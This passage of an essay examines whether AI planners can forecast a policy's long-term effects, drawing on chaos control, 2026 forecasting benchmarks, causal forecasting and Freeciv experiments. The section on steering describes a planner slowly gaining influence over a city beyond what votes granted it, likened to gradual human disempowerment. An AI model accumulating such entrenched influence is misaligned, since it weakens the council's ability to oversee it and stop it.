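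Rival planners could meet these conditions fairly closely. Suppose the city uses a planner to send out parking inspectors, and a delivery company uses an equally capable planner to decide where its vans should stop illegally. The city's planner may never learn to predict the vans' locations, and replacing both systems with stronger ones would not help. But Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regular averages, so the city might be able to forecast its yearly income from fines. The theorem wouldn't apply if the planners could read each other's instructions, because they would no longer be learning only from actions.

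Planners have better prospects if they use the same forecast. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, describe a process in which all players choose their best action given one public prediction. The algorithm that makes the prediction keeps its stated probabilities roughly in line with how often events occur. Over time, the frequencies of the players' joint actions approach a mixture of equilibria, and the public predictions are often close to an equilibrium. The delivery company would have little reason to share its forecasts with the inspectors, but two navigation companies that both want to avoid jams would have more reason to cooperate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention related work in which competing decision makers retrain at the same time and still settle, if people do not react too strongly.

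### Discoveries still to come

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a different objection, which applies even if nobody reads the forecast. According to an article on Mises Wire, he argued that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A person who could predict the exact content of a discovery would already know it, so it would no longer be a future discovery. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper extended the point to machines, arguing that no scientific predictor could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

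A planner could still predict a lot. One that has already worked out a better way to time traffic signals can predict that human engineers may find it too. A planner can also estimate how often discoveries occur, or make a forecast conditional on no major change, such as "Traffic will grow by 10% in ten years unless driverless cars become cheap." Popper accepted forecasts of what would happen under stated conditions, but rejected the claim that anyone could foresee the course of history as a whole.

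The argument is stronger when several equally capable planners are at work. Each may discover things the others have not, and those discoveries will change what the others have to predict. Suppose the city's planner expects deliveries to grow by 3% a year, and a retailer's planner then invents a way to combine orders that halves the number of vans. The city's planner could have foreseen this only by thinking of the invention first. If AI speeds up discovery in general, such surprises will also come more often, making the world harder to predict even though a stronger planner might predict further ahead.

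### Steering a chaotic system

Online commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos objected that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things, as professional pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board. Sometimes a planner can also control the unpredictable thing itself.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a chaotic system with very small adjustments. Such a system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating patterns, but all of them are unstable, so it soon drifts away from each one. The controller picks a useful pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and then slightly adjusts a setting at every step to keep the system there.

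The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaos:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

The value of x stays between 0 and 1, and r is adjustable. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. The simplest repeating pattern is a value that leads back to itself. Setting the next x equal to x gives x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744.

1. If x is a small distance d away from 0.744, the next value will be about −1.9 × d away. The error nearly doubles and changes sides at every step.
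2. Raising r by a small amount c raises the next value by about 0.744 × 0.256 × c, or 0.191c.
3. The two effects cancel if 0.191c = 1.9d, so c must be about ten times d.

For example, suppose x is 0.750, which is 0.006 too high. Without control, the next value is 0.731, which is 0.012 too low. If the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.964, the next value is 0.743, and almost all of the error is gone.

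*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) reports a simulation that uses this method. The map drives a larger chaotic system, and the controller may change r by at most 0.08, so it can act only when x is within about 0.008 of the target. The controller was switched on at step 50. Regular motion began at around step 117 and lasted until the controller stopped at step 400. Chaos returned about 50 steps later. Errors that grow 1.9-fold per step take roughly that long to grow from the size of a computer's rounding errors to a visible size.

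The controller works within the limit on prediction because it measures the system again before each adjustment, so it needs to predict only one step ahead. Fast measurement can therefore make up for poor long-range foresight. Physicists control unstable plasmas in fusion experiments in a similar way, with equipment that reacts very quickly but isn't especially sophisticated. Ott and colleagues also showed that a controller can work from measurements alone, without the system's equations. Within months, experimenters had used the method on a physical system.

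The method takes longer to start working when the permitted adjustments are smaller. Random disturbances can also knock the system out of the pattern, after which it moves chaotically until it happens to come close to the pattern again. In tests by Ott and colleagues, these interruptions were less frequent when the disturbances were weaker.

A city is a much harder case because it has far more than one variable, nobody can measure it exactly, and its people may resist. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) applies the same method to a mathematical model of an economy, but this doesn't show that a government could do the same with a real one. The objection about opponents also applies, because a delivery company whose vans the city is trying to redirect can adapt to each adjustment, while a plasma has no planner of its own.

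Planners can get in one another's way even when they want the same thing. Suppose two planners control r and measure the same error d, and each raises r by the correct amount without knowing about the other. Together they add 3.8d to the next value instead of 1.9d, so the new error is −1.9d + 3.8d, or 1.9d. The error grows as fast as it would with no control. If each planner made half the correction, the error would vanish. Two planners steering one city would therefore have to agree on who adjusts what, however capable they were.

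### What steering asks of the approver

The city's planner can promise more if it can steer events as they unfold. Its original proposal was a fixed set of signal timings, which it could not adjust if a jam formed on some future Tuesday. If it could measure the queues every minute and retime the signals, it would not have to know about the jam in advance. It might also be able to protect the shopping streets without knowing which one is at risk, by cutting rents wherever shops begin to close. It could then be reasonable to write in the summary that none of the three streets will decline.

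But the sentence would be true only while the planner, or someone acting on its advice, had the authority and money to intervene. An official who reads it as an ordinary forecast might approve the plan and cut the rent budget two years later, without knowing that the forecast depended on that money. The simulated system stayed regular for about 50 steps after its controller stopped. A street might similarly look healthy for a year or two after the support ended, making the cause of its later decline hard to see.

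The need for this authority is itself a systemic effect, because it builds up over time through many people's decisions. Shopkeepers sign long leases because they expect help with the rent, and banks lend to them on the same assumption. After ten years, the council could still legally end the scheme, but many people would lose money if it did. By then the planner would have more influence over the city than any single vote had given it, which resembles the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

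An honest summary would therefore state which outcomes depend on the planner continuing to steer, what it may adjust and by how much, who can stop it, and what would probably happen if they did. For the shopping streets, it might read: "I expect no street to lose more than a fifth of its shops while I can cut rents by up to 20%. If the council withdraws this power, one street will probably decline within a few years, but I cannot tell which."

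## How well AI systems forecast events as of late 2026

An official who reads that one street "will probably decline" needs to know how far to trust the planner's probabilities. Forecasting contests offer some evidence. In these contests, people and AI systems estimate how likely various events are, and the organizers score the estimates once the outcomes are known.

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, in a version that gives half the Good Judgment Project's figures. A forecast of 70% scores

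(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Even the best possible forecaster rarely scores 0, because cases that look identical can turn out differently. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions, or on questions of similar difficulty.

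### The record against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions" about published statistics, such as share prices and economic indicators. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the crowd's estimate or the trading price serves as a probability.

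In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another evaluates their reasoning and produces a final probability.

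AI forecasting had improved quickly. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found superforecasters still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. They mention that the economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to match top human forecasters in one or two years, a guess that now looks much better than the statistician Nate Silver's 10 to 15 years.

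The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots, chosen by their results on other questions. It scores the teams on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a team would lead by roughly 20 points if it gave the true outcome a probability of 70% and the other team gave it 57%.

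| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is like the difference between forecasts of 70% and 69.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, compared with nine in the spring. The best bot beat the other six, but a bot picked afterwards as the best of 274 is likely to have been lucky. Choosing good bots for the team also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

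AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. The best bot came 25th in one cup in 2025 and eighth out of 549 in the next. In spring 2026 an AI from the company Preseen came third. That September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won for the first time.

The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with professionals. It has only about 50 or 60 questions, and most entrants are amateurs who may skip many of them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, reports that a bot built on a general-purpose Claude model ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likens the cup results to exhibition matches, despite working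 with Preseen.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The summer results, published 12 days later, support "equal" better than "beat". Alexander adds that the leading systems are usually specialised, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

### A human baseline from 2024

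Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with forecasts humans made in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. In experiments by the Good Judgment Project, teams consistently outperformed individuals.

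The humans in the old baseline and the newer systems answered different questions, so their raw scores may not be directly comparable. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a statistical analysis of the benchmark, reports that on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have been settled, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, on a different set of questions.

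The adjustment could still be unfair if some questions make it easier to beat the market, and Dominus found that they do. Forecasters generally do best relative to the market when it is least certain. But correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so differences in the questions don't seem to explain Cassi's result, at least on market questions.

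No adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do today, working in teams and using AI for research. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment warns that a new round with the same design would update the baseline but would not test superforecasters working as they usually do.

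Metaculus's contest avoids the problem of an old baseline because the professionals and the bots forecast in the same season. In July, Good Judgment cited it as evidence that professionals led AI by a large margin. That fairly described the 2025 results, but the lead almost disappeared in the two seasons published since then. The objection about teamwork is stronger here, because combining ten people's forecasts may capture only part of what they would gain from discussion.

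### Forecasting or copying the market?

A system can do well on market questions without much insight by repeating the market's price. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent price for each question, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994.

Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts to see whether entrants had added anything to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were clearly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of so many entries will look good by luck. Market prices also accounted for most of the success of ForecastBench's own baseline models. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

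The main test compared forecasts with market prices from the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes this as a comparison with the prices that entrants saw in the questions, which were ten days older. The later prices were harder to beat. Where Dominus had both, the later prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier ones 0.0843, a difference of about a third of Cassi's measured lead over the market. No entrant clearly beat the later prices, but some may have improved on the prices they saw.

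The correction for 527 tests may also be too strict for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis. Taken separately, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, so luck is a less likely explanation for their leads. Cassi scored 76.6 on the index and the superforecasters 75.6, both well above the 70.9 that copying the prices would have earned. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

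Evidence from outside ForecastBench is mixed. *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment concludes that an AI anchored to markets cannot resist their overreactions, but this applies only to systems built to follow markets closely. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater was less accurate than heavily traded markets. Combining its forecasts with the market price still beat the price alone, so the forecasts must have contained some information that the price lacked.

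Skilled people can also still improve on prediction market prices. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by the company Good Judgment, compared forecasts from the day before the election for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Sixteen races is a very small sample, and the comparison did not include an AI.

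### A prediction that people are near the limit

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction appears in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and can be tested against the results above. Their argument for it has four steps.

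1. Machines far outdo people at tasks where human limitations, such as slow calculation, matter a great deal. Chess is an example.
2. Few real-world tasks are like this.
3. In geopolitical forecasting much of the error is irreducible, and trained people are already close to the limit.
4. However capable AI becomes, it therefore has little room to do better.

They especially have in mind teams of people, who may use simple automated tools. They also admit that the prediction is somewhat vague, because it is unclear how to treat minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often events happen. An AI might beat a team only because the team's 80% forecasts come true 75% of the time. A simple statistical correction to the team's forecasts could remove that advantage.

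The prediction has held so far. The bots have never beaten the professional team in Metaculus's contest, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes its results as closer to parity than to AI superiority. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have commented on the 2026 results. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) returned to the essay's general thesis and announced a book for 2027.

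But AI systems would also reach parity with human forecasters if they were on their way past them. Suppose the professionals have a Brier score of 0.080 on some set of questions. If the best achievable score is 0.075, AI systems will improve until they are roughly level with the professionals and then almost stop. If it is 0.040, they will pass 0.080 and keep improving. We can't tell which case we are in just from seeing an AI score 0.080.

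The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one point by the summer. The slowdown slightly suggests that the bots are near a ceiling, but two seasons are too few to tell. The spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 99 questions, so the bots could already have a lead too small to detect in this contest. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 320 questions, or more than three seasons at that rate.

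De Neufville gives reasons to expect further progress. AI forecasters still fail to read some web pages, misapply probability and become overconfident. If they can match professionals despite these faults, fixing the faults might put them ahead. De Neufville also argues that speed matters in forecasting, because an AI can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters would have had the time or ability to do.

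Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a person with an AI research assistant gets the same benefit. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. This makes their view harder to test, because AI working alone must be compared with people who use AI rather than with people working unaided.

Consistent errors in one direction are another reason to doubt that forecasters have reached a limit. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. If chance alone explained these errors, they would have overestimated it in some years, so they could presumably remove part of the error. But progress in AI is an unusual subject, and the pattern may not extend to elections or wars.

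### Results that could settle the matter

A lasting AI lead would be the strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If the bot team beat the professionals by five or ten points for several seasons, and correcting the professionals' calibration did not close the gap, it would be hard to maintain that people had been near the limit. If the bots' score stayed near zero through several more generations of much stronger models, the prediction would look increasingly likely to be right. A win in the current Metaculus Cup, which ends on 1 January 2027, would be weak evidence either way because luck affects the result too much.

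Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* offers a rough scale for judging what a meaningful lead might be. The average person scores 0, a crowd's combined forecast 25, the best AI forecaster 30 and professional superforecasters 35. Some of these figures are guesses. An AI that scored 37 would barely challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but one that scored 60 would lead the professionals by 25 points, two and a half times their lead over the crowd.

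Combining human and AI forecasts could provide evidence sooner, because AI does not have to outperform humans first. Suppose the professionals and the bots each have a Brier score of 0.080, and the average of their forecasts scores 0.065. Both groups must have been making avoidable errors, since existing information was enough to improve on either group's forecasts. If averaging hardly helped, both groups might be near the limit of what can be forecast, or they might be making the same mistakes.

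It would also help to compare AI working alone with people who use it. As long as people improve the best available system's forecasts, they contribute something it lacks. If their changes stopped helping or made the forecasts worse, it would be hard to defend the view that AI cannot outdo people who use it, at least for forecasting.

### Forecasts for weeks and months

All of these contests favour questions that resolve soon. Cassi's ForecastBench entry is dated 10 May 2026, and new systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, so its July score is based on outcomes that arrived within about ten weeks. In the spring contest described by Metaculus, every question concerned an event between January and May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

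Many of the questions are also fairly easy. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled. Good Judgment complains that some questions are about statistics, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and do not resemble the unfamiliar situations that its clients ask about.

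Skill with statistics is still valuable in a planner. AI seems to be strongest on dataset questions, which are often closer to average questions than to path questions. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the early leaderboard for dataset questions. If the invented city's planner did equally well, the head of transport could reasonably trust its forecast of next month's traffic counts.

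New traffic, however, builds up over a decade, and none of these contests tests forecasts of how much traffic a plan would add. An advantage at three months may not last for ten years, since errors may grow until a base rate does just as well. But slow changes in a large total can be easier to predict than a single election, and the contests cannot show which applies to traffic. If Cassi's system had forecast the city's traffic ten years ahead in May 2026, nobody could score the forecast until May 2036, and by then its developers would probably have replaced the system many times.

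## From forecasting events to finding the effects of a plan

To work out how much of the invented city's traffic in 2036 was caused by the new signals, a planner has to compare two futures, one with the signals and one without them. Even a perfect forecast of the traffic would not give the head of transport that comparison. The planner also has to think of effects that nobody has asked about, and look ahead by years or decades. It could do well in every forecasting contest without being good at any of this, because contestants mostly predict whether a named event will happen within a few months.

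### Forecasts with an "if"

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if some event or action occurs, such as the chance that traffic will grow by more than 10% if a city retimes its signals. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts made by AI, but there is little evidence on how good they are. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant.

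The experts Alexander consulted expected this ability to improve gradually. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The institute's test is about a year old, and over roughly the same period the bots in Metaculus's contest closed a 20-point gap with the professionals. So the weakness may have shrunk a lot, but as of November 2026 a new benchmark from the institute was still some months away.

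Some errors in conditional forecasts are visible without waiting for any outcome, because an ordinary forecast has to be a weighted average of the conditional ones:

P(growth) = P(growth if approved) × P(approved) + P(growth if rejected) × P(rejected)

Suppose the planner gives growth a 60% chance if the city approves the plan and 20% if it doesn't, and thinks approval is as likely as rejection. Its overall forecast should then be 40%. If it answers 55%, at least one of its numbers must be wrong. The two conditional forecasts are more useful than their average to someone deciding whether to approve the plan, as the company FutureSearch tells its customers in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*.

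*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures contradictions between forecasts by how much money a gambler could be certain of making from them. For example, suppose a planner gives a 50% chance that traffic will grow by more than 5%, and a 60% chance that it will grow by more than 10%. A gambler can buy a bet that pays £1 on the first for 50p and sell one that pays £1 on the second for 60p. If the gambler has to pay out on the second bet, they also collect on the first, so they make at least 10p whatever happens.

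Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. The incoherence was worse when the events had richer logical links, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. This is worrying for planning, because traffic, bus use and shop closures are closely linked. Passing such a test would be much weaker evidence about a planner than failing it, since consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

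### When a common cause misleads

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead an approver. The head of transport needs a *causal forecast*, which gives the difference an action would make compared with not taking it.

Imagine 200 cities, half of them with fast-growing economies. The growing cities are more likely to retime their traffic signals, because their roads are crowded, and their traffic is more likely to increase whether or not they do. The table shows the number of cities where traffic grows by more than 10% in ten years.

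| | Signals retimed | Signals unchanged | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cities | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 points |
| Other cities | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 points |
| All cities | 62 of 100 (62%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 34 points |

Someone who knows only that a city has retimed its signals should forecast 62%, and will score well by doing so. But an official who compares this with 28% will think the signals raise the chance of extra traffic by 34 points, when they raise it by 10. The rest of the difference comes from the economy. To remove it, the planner can compare like with like and then average over all the cities:

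P(growth if the city retimes) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

P(growth if it does not) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Duranton and Turner had the same problem with highways, so they used old railways and expedition routes. Prediction markets can't easily solve it because they pay out on observable events, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Alexander's experts suggested that AI could build causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background factors give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is impractical for a person but easy for a machine. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

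The method depends on choosing the right factors. If the planner overlooks a common cause, its estimate stays biased. Including a factor that the plan itself changes can also bias the estimate. For example, if the planner compared only cities whose ring roads were equally busy in the tenth year, it would conclude that retiming brings no new traffic, because the comparison held traffic constant.

### Replaying a game with one change

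Researchers can observe both futures if the world is a computer game. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations found cities, trade, do research and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the method.

1. They stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on every civilisation.
2. They copy the saved game and change one thing, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.
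3. They play the altered game to a later turn.
4. They score the forecasts for the altered game against what happened in it.

When Lee and colleagues told nine AI models about a change, the models' forecasts for the altered game improved modestly on average. In a related check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without the change and 0.360 when forecasting the effects of the switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Adding a condition with no real content left the score nearly unchanged at 0.165, so conditional wording alone did not cause the worse score. Lee and colleagues present these runs, which cover only two kinds of change, as a demonstration of the method.

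Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, went much further, with 475 Freeciv worlds, eleven language models and eleven kinds of change. They also made placebo changes, which should have had almost no effect. To see how well a model judged the size of an effect, they calculated

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. Suppose three policies change a city's traffic by +10, −4 and +2 points, and a planner predicts +25, −10 and +2. The planner gets every direction right, but its errors add up to 21 points, while the actual effects add up to 16, ignoring signs. Its capture is therefore 1 − 21/16, or about −0.31, which is worse than predicting no effect.

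The models did much the same. In the main setting, ten of the eleven predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven had negative capture, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice as large as the actual effect. Most models also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. If the head of transport asked such a model how the plan would affect bus use, it would probably describe an effect whether or not there was one.

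Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably predict skill at causal forecasting. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as treasuries and city counts, but it scored half as well as Claude Opus 5 on the direction of effects. The two skills are still somewhat related, because models' overall scores on the benchmark, which combine several abilities, correlated positively with their scores on real-world forecasting leaderboards.

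The most encouraging result for the argument for foresight came when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual containing the game's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds. Its capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and it largely stopped reacting to placebos. Even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game's state and rules could reach only about 0.39, because chance makes two runs of the same game differ. Much of the model's original error therefore came from correctable ignorance of how the game worked.

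Nobody has a rulebook for a city, but measurements such as Duranton and Turner's elasticity provide some of the same information. The results also probably understate what AI could do by autumn 2026, because the eleven models did not include the strongest ones from that time, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Experiments on people offer another test, because random assignment rules out common causes as an explanation for the measured effects. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, which had measured 476 effects. Its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments that the model could not have read about.

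The correlation is impressive, but it would be just as high if the model had doubled every effect, which is the kind of error Li and colleagues found. People also answer a survey alone and in a few minutes. The result suggests that a planner could predict how drivers will respond to a leaflet about the new signals, but it is much weaker evidence that the planner could predict what happens after those drivers have spent five years affecting one another's journeys.

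### Effects that nobody asked about

The Freeciv researchers told the models which quantities to forecast. The head of transport asked only about commuting times, so a planner would have to think of the shopping streets for itself.

Chenkai Sun and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025). They collected 100 scenarios in which a request that looks harmless could lead to indirect harm. Having a model project how its advice might spread through society over time improved results on the scenarios by more than 20%. Models apparently overlook some effects that they can find when made to look further ahead. But the people who build such a test must be able to recognise each harm when they see it, so the test mainly measures how well a model finds effects that people can already think of, rather than those that human analysts miss.

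A planner can always find more effects by listing more guesses. Suppose the traffic plan has 100 systemic effects. One planner lists 500 possibilities, of which 80 are real, and another lists 50, of which 40 are real. The first finds twice as many effects, but 84% of its list is false alarms, compared with 20% of the second's. An official with only an afternoon to check a list would learn more from the second. The same problem arose when a computer ranked Swanson's fish oil below a thousand other candidates. In a real city nobody could calculate these percentages, because nobody has a complete list of effects to compare with the planner's.

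Researchers could use Freeciv to produce that list by playing the altered and unaltered games many times and recording every quantity that differed by more than chance. They could then ask a model, without further hints, "What will this change affect?" Neither *CivWorldBench* nor *ForecastBench-Sim* includes such a test.

Li and colleagues came closest to one when they had four models advise another model that was playing the game. The player had treated a conditional risk of losing cities as a certainty. Claude Opus 5 pointed this out and redirected the remaining gold to one fortified defender, which saved two cities. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed raising taxes to prepare for an attack, but the attack never came and the higher taxes slowed research somewhat.

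On average, advice from these two models raised the player's score by 1.28 and 1.40 points compared with letting the player review its own plan. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66 points, although Kimi was better than both at plain forecasting. The comparison covered only 36 worlds, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that someone who chooses a planner by its forecasting scores could choose the wrong one.

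### Forecasts over decades

Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts had been, and explained in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* why we can learn so little from old ones. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 that didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. For example, whether 400 cities had more than a million people by 2000, as one forecast predicted, depends on what counts as a city. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to score them, and left no simple baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser commissioned a study to check at least 400 old forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from too.

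Tetlock's research avoids most of these faults, but the questions in the Good Judgment Project were mostly about events one to six months ahead. An earlier project of his included questions up to 25 years ahead. When he published its results in 2005, few forecasts of ten years or more had come due, so his "long-term" results were mostly for forecasts of three to five years. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

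Tetlock and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with forecasts about things that change slowly, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* reports that the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07, which it describes as respectable. But a low score is easier to get when change is rare. If 7.5% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 7.5% every time will score about 0.07 without knowing anything about the individual cases. The study is still some evidence against the idea that all forecasts are worthless after five years. It gives more reason to trust long-range forecasts of slow-moving totals, such as a city's traffic, than forecasts of which street will decline.

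Rare events also make it hard to judge planners by their track records. *Hurdles* gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance each year. There is a 67% chance that it never happens in 20 years, in which case a forecaster who ignored it will score slightly better than one who correctly said 2% every year. A city that picked its planner by these scores would tend to pick one that leaves out rare effects.

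*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable AI models can be less accurate than less capable ones at long horizons. In Freeciv, the correlation between a model's general capability and the accuracy of its estimates was +0.67 at 30 turns but −0.42 at 210 turns. In 1,339 local measles seasons between 1928 and 1962, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.42 at 16 weeks. More capable models also did worse on Covid cases, on US house prices before the crash and on hyperinflation.

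In each of these cases, growth accelerates and then crashes. More capable models are better at spotting the acceleration, so they extend it further, and their high estimates are enormously wrong. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. When Merrill and colleagues tested steady growth followed by the same kind of crash, the more capable models did better than the less capable ones.

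Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for Covid but made no difference for hyperinflation. Yes-or-no questions hid the problem entirely, because a forecast that prices will pass some threshold is equally right whether the underlying estimate is that they will double or rise a millionfold. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges of values to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which should make such errors easier to see.

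In the invented city, this error is more likely with shop closures than with new traffic. Traffic growth slows as the roads fill up, but each shop closure makes the next more likely, so closures may accelerate for a time and then stop abruptly when the council steps in.

People forecasting AI have recently made the opposite mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by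 the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He says such errors arose partly because, after progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster trend didn't last. He also misread the early scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20% on the curve that such tests usually follow.

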